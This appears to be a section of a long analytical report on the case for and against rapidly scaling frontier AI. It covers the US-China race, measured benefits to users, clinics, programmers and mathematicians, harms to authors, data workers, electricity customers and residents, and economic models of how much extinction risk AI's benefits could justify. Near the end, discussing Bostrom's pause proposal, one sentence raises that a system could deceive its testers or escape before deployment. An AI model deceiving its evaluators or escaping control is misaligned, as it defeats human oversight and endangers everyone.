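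In the same essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on safety and for measures to widen America's lead over the next 3 to 5 years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, called the two aims contradictory. Global Times is a state-backed newspaper with its own interest in ending American controls on chip exports. The aims can also be compatible, since a country can negotiate from strength. But a government is unlikely to accept limits on its AI if it believes the other side wants them in order to stay ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, argued that treating AI as a zero-sum game makes shared risks harder to manage, and called for the two countries to work together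 where neither can handle the consequences alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the case for racing in terms of national self-interest, but the companies say their mission is to benefit humanity. To make a moral case for racing, someone has to show that an American victory would be much better for the world, including for the people of the losing country. Amodei's argument about permanent repression is a serious attempt to show this. It supports preventing an authoritarian government from dominating the world, which is a narrower aim than giving American companies the largest possible lead.

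That difference matters because nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it had to be, and none of them had a clear answer. China trailed in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet Americans kept describing it as catching up, often citing its electricity supply or its engineers, which matter less at the frontier than advanced chips. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent objection to any limit on speed. A company or government that wants to use China as a reason for scaling now and slowing later would have to name the lead at which it will slow down, and then slow down when it gets there.

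## Who has gained from scaling so far, and who has paid?

Most of the companies' arguments for scaling concern benefits that AI has yet to bring. But many people have used large language models since late 2022, and researchers have begun to measure who gains from them. The evidence on who has lost is rougher and comes from court rulings, payroll records and electricity prices.

### What AI is worth to its users

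Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so sales are a poor guide to their value. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate what the tools are worth to users.

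The average rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying $124.50 by 115 million American users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion the year before. Consumers worldwide paid the leading AI companies only about $14 billion in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the value.

A minority of users account for much of that total. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. Around 12 per cent would not have given it up even for $500, and since 12 per cent of $500 is $60, they account for roughly half of the average. If every user valued AI as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion. That would be a worse estimate because it ignores heavy users' larger gains, which are real, but the typical American gains far less than the headline figure suggests.

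The answers were also hypothetical, as nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this bias affects both surveys about equally, which makes the growth more reliable than the level. They counted no valuation above $500, so the total could also be too low. The total leaves out effects on people other than the users.

The median rose from 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024 to about $3.40 in July 2025, which is some evidence in favour of scaling. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but people also found new uses for AI and formed habits around it. The survey also compared having AI with having none, so it can't show how much users would lose if they had only last year's models, which is the comparison that matters for the pace of scaling.

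### Who has access

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures in IT-Online. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 27.5 per cent in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South, and the gap is widening. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 per cent. The United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, comes 21st with 31.3 per cent.

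These numbers are uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on a survey in which 56 per cent of American adults used generative AI, almost twice Microsoft's figure. At Microsoft's rate, their estimate of consumer surplus would fall from $172 billion to about $96 billion.

Better models won't close much of the gap in AI use between countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computer or phone. In some of the poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten uses it. Use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mainly speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access. Training models to work better in those languages would help, and Microsoft credits such improvements for part of the recent growth in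 AI use in Asia. But a company that wants to benefit all of humanity soon would do more for half the world by paying for connections than by training a larger model.

### Medical care

Clinics in Nairobi have produced some of the best evidence of benefits outside rich countries. Penda Health runs 16 of them, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records system. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

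*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model.

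Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

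A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one would still be worth having at 4 cents per patient. The clinicians with AI also wrote better notes and treatment plans. One obstacle was that these clinicians often didn't take the AI's advice. Reviewers of 1,000 red warnings rated about 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in fewer than 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent.

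Patients who consult a chatbot directly may gain even less. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

### Software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most professions, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but put out only 30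 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it. Their estimates imply that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so additional code mostly waits for reviewers. Users haven't gained much either. New apps have multiplied in the Apple and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The data exclude most software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

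*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* led by Simone Daniotti, found a smaller effect with earlier data. AI was writing an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and this had raised developers' output by 3.6 per cent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* adds that inexperienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

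The Wall Street economist Torsten Slok goes much further, telling clients that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. The Los Angeles Times quotes this claim without the data behind it. Bottlenecks are a less drastic explanation for weak profits, since companies may have bought the tools before reorganising the work around them.

### Mathematics

The clearest evidence that frontier models can produce something new comes from mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof line by line. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as the count does for points in a square grid. The model showed how to arrange points so that the count is at least n^(1+ε), where ε is a fixed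 number above zero.

A square grid corresponds to a simple number system, the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The model replaced it with a sequence of ever larger number systems that contain many more numbers of size 1. Each system forms a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting a suitable piece of it onto a plane gives a set of points with many unit distances. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and published their own version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In one worked example ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed value above zero disproves the conjecture.

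Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the tools were already known and only their use on this problem seems new. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample.

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, later proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every branching pattern of a given size. In *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), mathematicians already working on a related problem extended that proof to a more general conjecture. The extended version is also available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

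Both results probably needed a frontier model, so they are better evidence that scaling has benefits than the clinics or the apps are. So far, though, mainly mathematicians have gained from them.

### The argument of *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that the pursuit of scale explains both OpenAI's success and the harm she attributes to it. Deck's review, *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025), sets out Hao's reasoning. Scaling takes more text than anyone can select with care, so OpenAI collected as much of the internet as it could. That text included the worst of what people post, so OpenAI needed workers to help filter its models' output. Scaling also takes data centres, which need land, electricity and water, often in places whose residents had little say.

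Hao compares this to the European empires, which extracted resources and labour from other people while describing their expansion as progress. In her account, the mission serves to justify scaling, because almost any harm to particular people looks small beside a promise to all of humanity. *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, an interview with Hao on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, summarises Altman's goal as "scale at all costs" and says this has displaced research into more inventive kinds of AI. Hao proposes smaller models for specific tasks and fair pay for data workers.

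Her argument could hold for one kind of extraction but not another, so the evidence on data, labour and resources should be assessed separately.

### Writers and copyright

Writers, newspapers, artists and record companies have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission or payment. The best-known settlement came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in California. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, because its purpose was very different from the books' own. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and Alsup ruled that keeping these in a permanent library was not fair use.

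Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The payment covered the piracy but not the training. The court never decided whether a model's output can infringe copyright, because the authors had not claimed that Claude's output did. Alsup's ruling also does not bind other judges. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had presented too little evidence. But he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI can flood the market with work that competes with the originals.

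Even if every court sides with Alsup, that would settle only what companies may legally do without permission. An author whose book Anthropic bought second-hand and scanned was paid nothing and had no say. Authors who use AI share in the gains, but a novelist whose sales fall because of AI-written books may lose more than she gains from using a chatbot.

### Data workers

Hao's case is strongest on labour. In 2021 Mophat Okinyi worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to OpenAI. He read sexual content that language models had generated, including descriptions of child abuse, to help OpenAI train a filter to catch it. Deck reports that he had to review 15,000 items a month for less than $13 a day. Assuming 22 working days a month, he earned less than two cents per item. He became depressed, and Hao writes that this contributed to his wife leaving him.

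Companies often reply that such wages are normal locally and that workers accept the jobs freely, and a poorly paid job can indeed be better than the alternatives. But this defense is weaker when the work causes psychological injury and the buyer could easily pay more. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, about what Okinyi earned in a day. ChatGPT also depended on his work, because filtering made it safe enough to sell.

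Hao also profiles a refugee in Colombia who labelled training data for pennies on a gig-work platform, which suggests that the problem was not confined to Sama. But two workers' experiences can't show what is typical, or how many people work under such conditions now.

### Electricity and air

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA expects their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, a little more than Japan uses today, and their share of world electricity demand to rise from 1.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films.

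AI accounts for much of the growth in data centres' electricity use. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from data centres rose by 17 per cent that year, compared with 3 per cent for electricity overall. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that the IEA's figure for growth at AI-focused data centres was 50 per cent. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If it fell tenfold while total use rose by half, people must have run about 15 times as many tasks, or switched to much heavier ones. Greater efficiency has made AI cheaper to use but has not reduced its total electricity use.

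A small share of world demand can still be a large burden in one place. The largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as two million households. In the region of the eastern United States that the grid operator PJM serves, customers bear the cost of paying power companies in advance to guarantee supply. The market's independent monitor calculated that existing and planned data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. Households pay part of the increase whether or not they use AI.

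New demand doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, American states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. A data centre lowers other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity and raises them if companies have to build new power plants and lines.

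In Memphis, Tennessee, residents faced pollution as well. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a large data centre there in 2024 and ran gas turbines on the site because the grid could not yet supply enough power. In 2025 an environmental law group published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, none of which had an air permit. The company claimed that temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025 the county approved 15 of them. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood already surrounded by heavy industry.

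How much harm the turbines did is disputed. Tests for the city found no dangerous pollution levels, but critics objected that the testers had not measured ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The lack of consent is less in doubt, since xAI ran the turbines for about a year before the county decided whether to allow them.

### Water and a thousandfold error

Hao's most striking figure about resources was wrong. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this implied each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025), he suggested that Hao had confused litres with cubic metres.

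Hao (2025) confirmed the error and traced it to a Chilean government document that gave the wrong unit. WIRED (2025) reported the correction as part of a wider dispute over AI's use of water. With the right units, the data centre could draw 5.33 billion litres a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion that the residents used. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population".

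Even the 5.33 billion litres is a maximum, because it is the amount Google would be permitted to draw. Masley points out that companies request enough for the hottest day with every machine running. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its allowance. He estimates that the Chilean centre would have added around 3 per cent to the demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. Hao kept the permitted figure because nobody knows how much less a site that doesn't exist yet would use, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise its allowance at three data centres in Spain by 48 per cent.

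Hao also corrected her claim about AI's water use worldwide. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study she cited, that was the amount withdrawn, most of which power stations use for cooling and return to the river. The study estimated that about a tenth as much would be consumed, meaning that it would evaporate. She replaced "consume" with "use".

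*Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) argues more broadly that data centres are not especially resource-intensive compared with other industries. The evidence on water largely supports this. The Chilean example is also weak evidence about scaling, because Google proposed the data centre in 2019, years before the boom in generative AI.

Hao's argument about consent still holds after the correction. In Uruguay, the researcher Daniel Pena had to sue the environment ministry to learn how much water a planned Google data centre would use, and he won in 2023. Masley puts that amount at about 0.3 per cent of the municipal supply. If so, residents had little to fear from the project, but they were entitled to find that out without going to court. Masley describes such projects as a simple trade in which a country gets more industry to tax. Pena says that companies come for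 cheap water and tax-free land, and create poorly paid jobs. Who is right depends on the terms of each deal, so the claim of a fair trade is hard to believe when those terms are secret.

### Entry-level jobs

Brynjolfsson also studied AI's effect on jobs with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, using payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

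Other researchers doubt that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring juniors. The decline also started before most employers used AI much. The Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations across the American economy had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had not changed pay or hours by more than 1 per cent.

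These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a decline among young workers in a few occupations could be too small to show up in the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also compared workers within the same company, so a general hiring freeze at technology firms can't explain their result, though a freeze that mainly affected junior programmers could. The coding studies make it plausible that AI had an effect, because AI does work that juniors used to do and leaves reviewing to experienced people. The Danish data end too early to capture the latest coding agents.

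If AI is responsible for the lost jobs, the people harmed are those at the start of their careers. Many of them also use chatbots, but a free chatbot, worth $11 a month to the median user, is poor compensation for a job.

### Did the benefits need this scale?

Some of the benefits did not need frontier models. Before Penda tried language models, it used simple decision trees to remind clinicians of national guidelines for common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, this raised adherence to the guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. The decision trees covered only a narrow range of cases, so Penda moved on to a general model. It chose GPT-4o, a fast model from 2024, because clinicians needed answers in time to act on them, and slower reasoning models would have taken too long. Korom and colleagues, who included OpenAI employees, write that the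 main bottleneck in medical AI is "no longer better models" but getting them into use.

Specialised systems can achieve a lot with little compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. The company has since released more than 200 million predicted structures for free, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Few AI products have a better claim to benefit humanity. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and most problems have no such archive. A protein model also can't do other jobs, such as helping a clinical officer treat a feverish child.

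Small general models are another alternative to scale. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years. Capabilities that once required the largest models soon become cheap enough for a clinic in Nairobi to use.

Defenders of scaling can reasonably reply that many cheap models are distilled from expensive ones, and that GPT-4o was itself a frontier model when OpenAI released it. If nobody had paid for the large models, Penda might have had nothing suitable to buy. Newer tools also do more. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 per cent, while interactive agents brought the rise to 140 per cent and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. They also found that the effects grew around major model launches.

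So large models came first and made many of today's widely shared benefits possible. That is a reason to have built them, and perhaps to build the next ones, but it leaves open how fast to build. If frontier development slowed by a year, the cheap versions of future capabilities would arrive up to a year later, and people would lose something by waiting. The loss would be smallest in fields like Penda's or app development, where human bottlenecks already limit the benefits of existing models, and largest in fields like mathematics, where the newest model can do what the last one couldn't.

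### Which costs could companies avoid?

Underpaying data workers is the easiest of these harms to avoid. OpenAI could have paid Okinyi five times as much and still spent less than ten cents per item. Higher pay wouldn't undo the trauma, but shorter shifts and proper counselling would reduce it, and both would cost little compared with chips.

Companies could also pay for books. Paying the settlement's $3,000 for each of seven million pirated copies would cost $21 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic has committed to spend on compute, and a negotiated licence would probably cost far less than a penalty for piracy. Getting everyone's consent is harder, because training data include posts and web pages by hundreds of millions of people, and no company could negotiate with each of them. A model trained only on work whose creators had agreed would have much less data, so at the present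 scale it is almost unavoidable that some people's work is used without their individual consent. Companies could still honour requests to opt out, or pay into a common fund.

A data center's water use depends mostly on its design and location. Google dropped its plan for a water-cooled data center in Cerrillos after local opposition and a court ruling, and said in 2024 that it would start again with air cooling, which generally uses less water but more electricity.

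The pollution in Memphis came more from haste than from the data centre's size. xAI could have waited for grid power or fitted better pollution controls before starting. Haste also contributes to higher household bills, because electricity prices rise most when demand grows faster than companies can build power plants. Regulators can also make data centres pay their share. In 2025, Ohio approved a rule requiring new large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

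AI companies can buy cleaner power, but they can't scale at the present rate without using a great deal of electricity.

Job losses are even more closely tied to the companies' aims. Under OpenAI's older, economic definition, AGI would do most paid work better than people, so if the company succeeds, employers will need fewer workers. Governments could tax the gains to support people who lose their jobs, and companies could help fund this. But a company can't promise such a transfer alone, and workers in countries without AI companies would depend on the generosity of governments they didn't elect.

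## How much risk would the promised benefits justify?

If AI delivers cures for most major diseases, most of the harm it has done so far will look small by comparison, but a catastrophe would not. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of that risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much existential risk the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from almost none to 97 per cent, mainly because they make different assumptions about the value of money, longer lives and future people.

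### Betting on growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the long-run American rate. Each year of running it also carries a chance of killing everyone. Jones tries chances of 1 and 2 per cent, and admits he made up both figures. In his model, society should keep running the AI as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives put at risk.

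To compare the two, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent the AI adds, so society should switch it on. At a 2 per cent chance, the loss is 12 per cent, more than the AI adds, so society should never switch it on.

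As people get richer, another dollar does less for them and life becomes more valuable relative to money. In the 1 per cent case, society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

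Economists measure curvature by a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

A one-off bet makes the effect easier to see. Suppose AI would immediately multiply everyone's consumption by 10, but with probability p would kill everyone instead. Count death as zero and present well-being as 6, so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility, success raises well-being by the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3, to 8.3. The bet breaks even when

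(1 − p) × 8.3 = 6

which makes p equal to 2.3/8.3, or about 28 per cent. With risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Success raises it from 6 to 6.9, and the break-even risk is 0.9/6.9, or 13 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise well-being only to 7 and the acceptable risk to 14 per cent.

These figures cover only people now alive and assume that nobody would get richer without AI. In a fuller version of the model, Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. This halves the acceptable risk for infinite consumption, from 14 to 7 per cent. For an AI that brings 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent with risk aversion of 2 and 1.9 per cent with risk aversion of 3.

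### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with risk aversion of 3. Longer lives justify more risk than extra money does because money has diminishing returns, whereas extra years are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Someone who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of death to double their lifespan. Jones's limits are lower because he gives later years less weight.

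The experts' median risk estimate of 5 or 10 per cent is therefore too high if AI brings only wealth, but well within the limit if it doubles lifespans. To justify such a risk, a company has to rely mainly on life extension, and on far more of it than curing particular diseases would bring. Demographers estimate that eliminating every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

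Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, the limit falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit can exceed 90 per cent, since all those future people would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. With a fixed number of births each year, the limit is 50 per cent.

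All these limits come from comparing using AI now with never using it. They help decide whether to ban AI permanently, but they don't settle how fast to go, because a generation that waits can still have AI later. Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until it reduces the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing is best under some assumptions.

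### The price of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Thirty million is 0.37 per cent of 8.2 billion, so a year's delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the risk of killing everyone by about 0.4 percentage points.

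To justify a one-year delay, a year of safety work must remove only about a twenty-fifth of the risk if the risk is 10 per cent, but more than a third if it is 1 per cent. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the risk is anywhere near the experts' median, the delay is easily justified by this measure.

The break-even figure also depends on what one counts:

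| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.4 percentage points |
| Their remaining years of life | 0.3 billion years | 330 billion years | 0.1 percentage points |
| Lives, including births over the next 1,000 years | 30 million lives | about 140 billion lives | 0.02 percentage points |

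In the second row, each person AI saves is assumed to live another 10 years, because most people who die are old, while the average person alive has 40 years left. If AI could make old people young again, the figure would go back up to about 0.4, because each death during the delay would then mean centuries of lost life, as would each death in a catastrophe. The third row is based on 130 million births a year.

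Halving deaths immediately is a generous assumption, given how long new drugs take to reach patients. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the figure in the top row would be less than 0.1.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached almost opposite conclusions about delay, 23 years apart. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. On his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that reckoning, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by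 even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the benefits and risks to people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of survival is above 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, which means a risk of killing everyone below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit on that risk would be 33 per cent.

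The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. The 2003 paper said that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die before the benefits arrived. In an online note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. None of the companies' mission statements specifies whether "humanity" includes people not yet born, although the answer changes how long a delay would be acceptable by a factor of several million.

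Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the launch threshold is about 19 per cent. A society that starts with a risk of 20 per cent should then wait only eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent should wait about nine years.

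These waits are too short because they assume a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are far from old age. With realistic death rates, including a gradual rise as today's population ages, the same formula puts the threshold at around 7 per cent, and the society that starts at 20 per cent should wait about ten years. On these figures, existing people still gain from superintelligence, but they have much less reason to hurry.

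In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once developers can study the system they intend to launch. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. This is a more careful form of the companies' argument that safety researchers need frontier models. His plan assumes that developers can pause at that point, though he concedes that a company has less room to do so when its lead is only a few months. It also assumes that the main danger comes at deployment, but a system that could deceive its testers or escape might cause the catastrophe during the pause.

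The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His reading fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second, and Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as shifting work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban.

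### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether safety and growth conflict. They start with dangers that existing technology poses, such as nuclear weapons. Freezing technology would leave these dangers in place, and a society that ran a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction every year would almost certainly destroy itself eventually. If more advanced technology is safer, reaching it sooner reduces the total risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century and about 5 per cent over half a century.

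Wealth also helps because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason that life becomes more valuable in Jones's model. Risk can then rise as society becomes advanced enough to destroy itself, and fall once society is rich enough to pay for protection. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the chance of long-term survival at 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

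The second mechanism requires a government that keeps moving resources from consumption to safety until another dollar would do equal good in either use. The government needn't care much about the distant future, but it does have to respond as dangers and incomes grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge research arguing that actual policy falls far short of this, and they accept that a severe and lasting failure could reverse their result. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, includes the objection that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are, in which case wealth would fund the race as well as safety.

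Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when all technology speeds up evenly, whereas AI companies are speeding up one technology. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. The equivalent for AI would be to speed up medical applications and methods of controlling AI while general capabilities advance more slowly.

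Some of AI's dangers also come from building new systems, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these transition risk. Without a policy response, speed doesn't change the total risk if each new system is equally dangerous however quickly it follows the last. If haste makes each system more dangerous, for example because developers have less time to test it, faster progress increases the total risk. A large enough increase in safety spending can offset this, but they call the overall effect ambiguous. Loss of control over AI is largely a transition risk, so their strongest result doesn't cover the danger that worries AI companies most.

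A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but not for the greatest possible speed, because growth above the safest rate would increase the risk again.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who decides about their own operation, a company that builds superintelligence decides for about eight billion people, almost none of whom it has asked.

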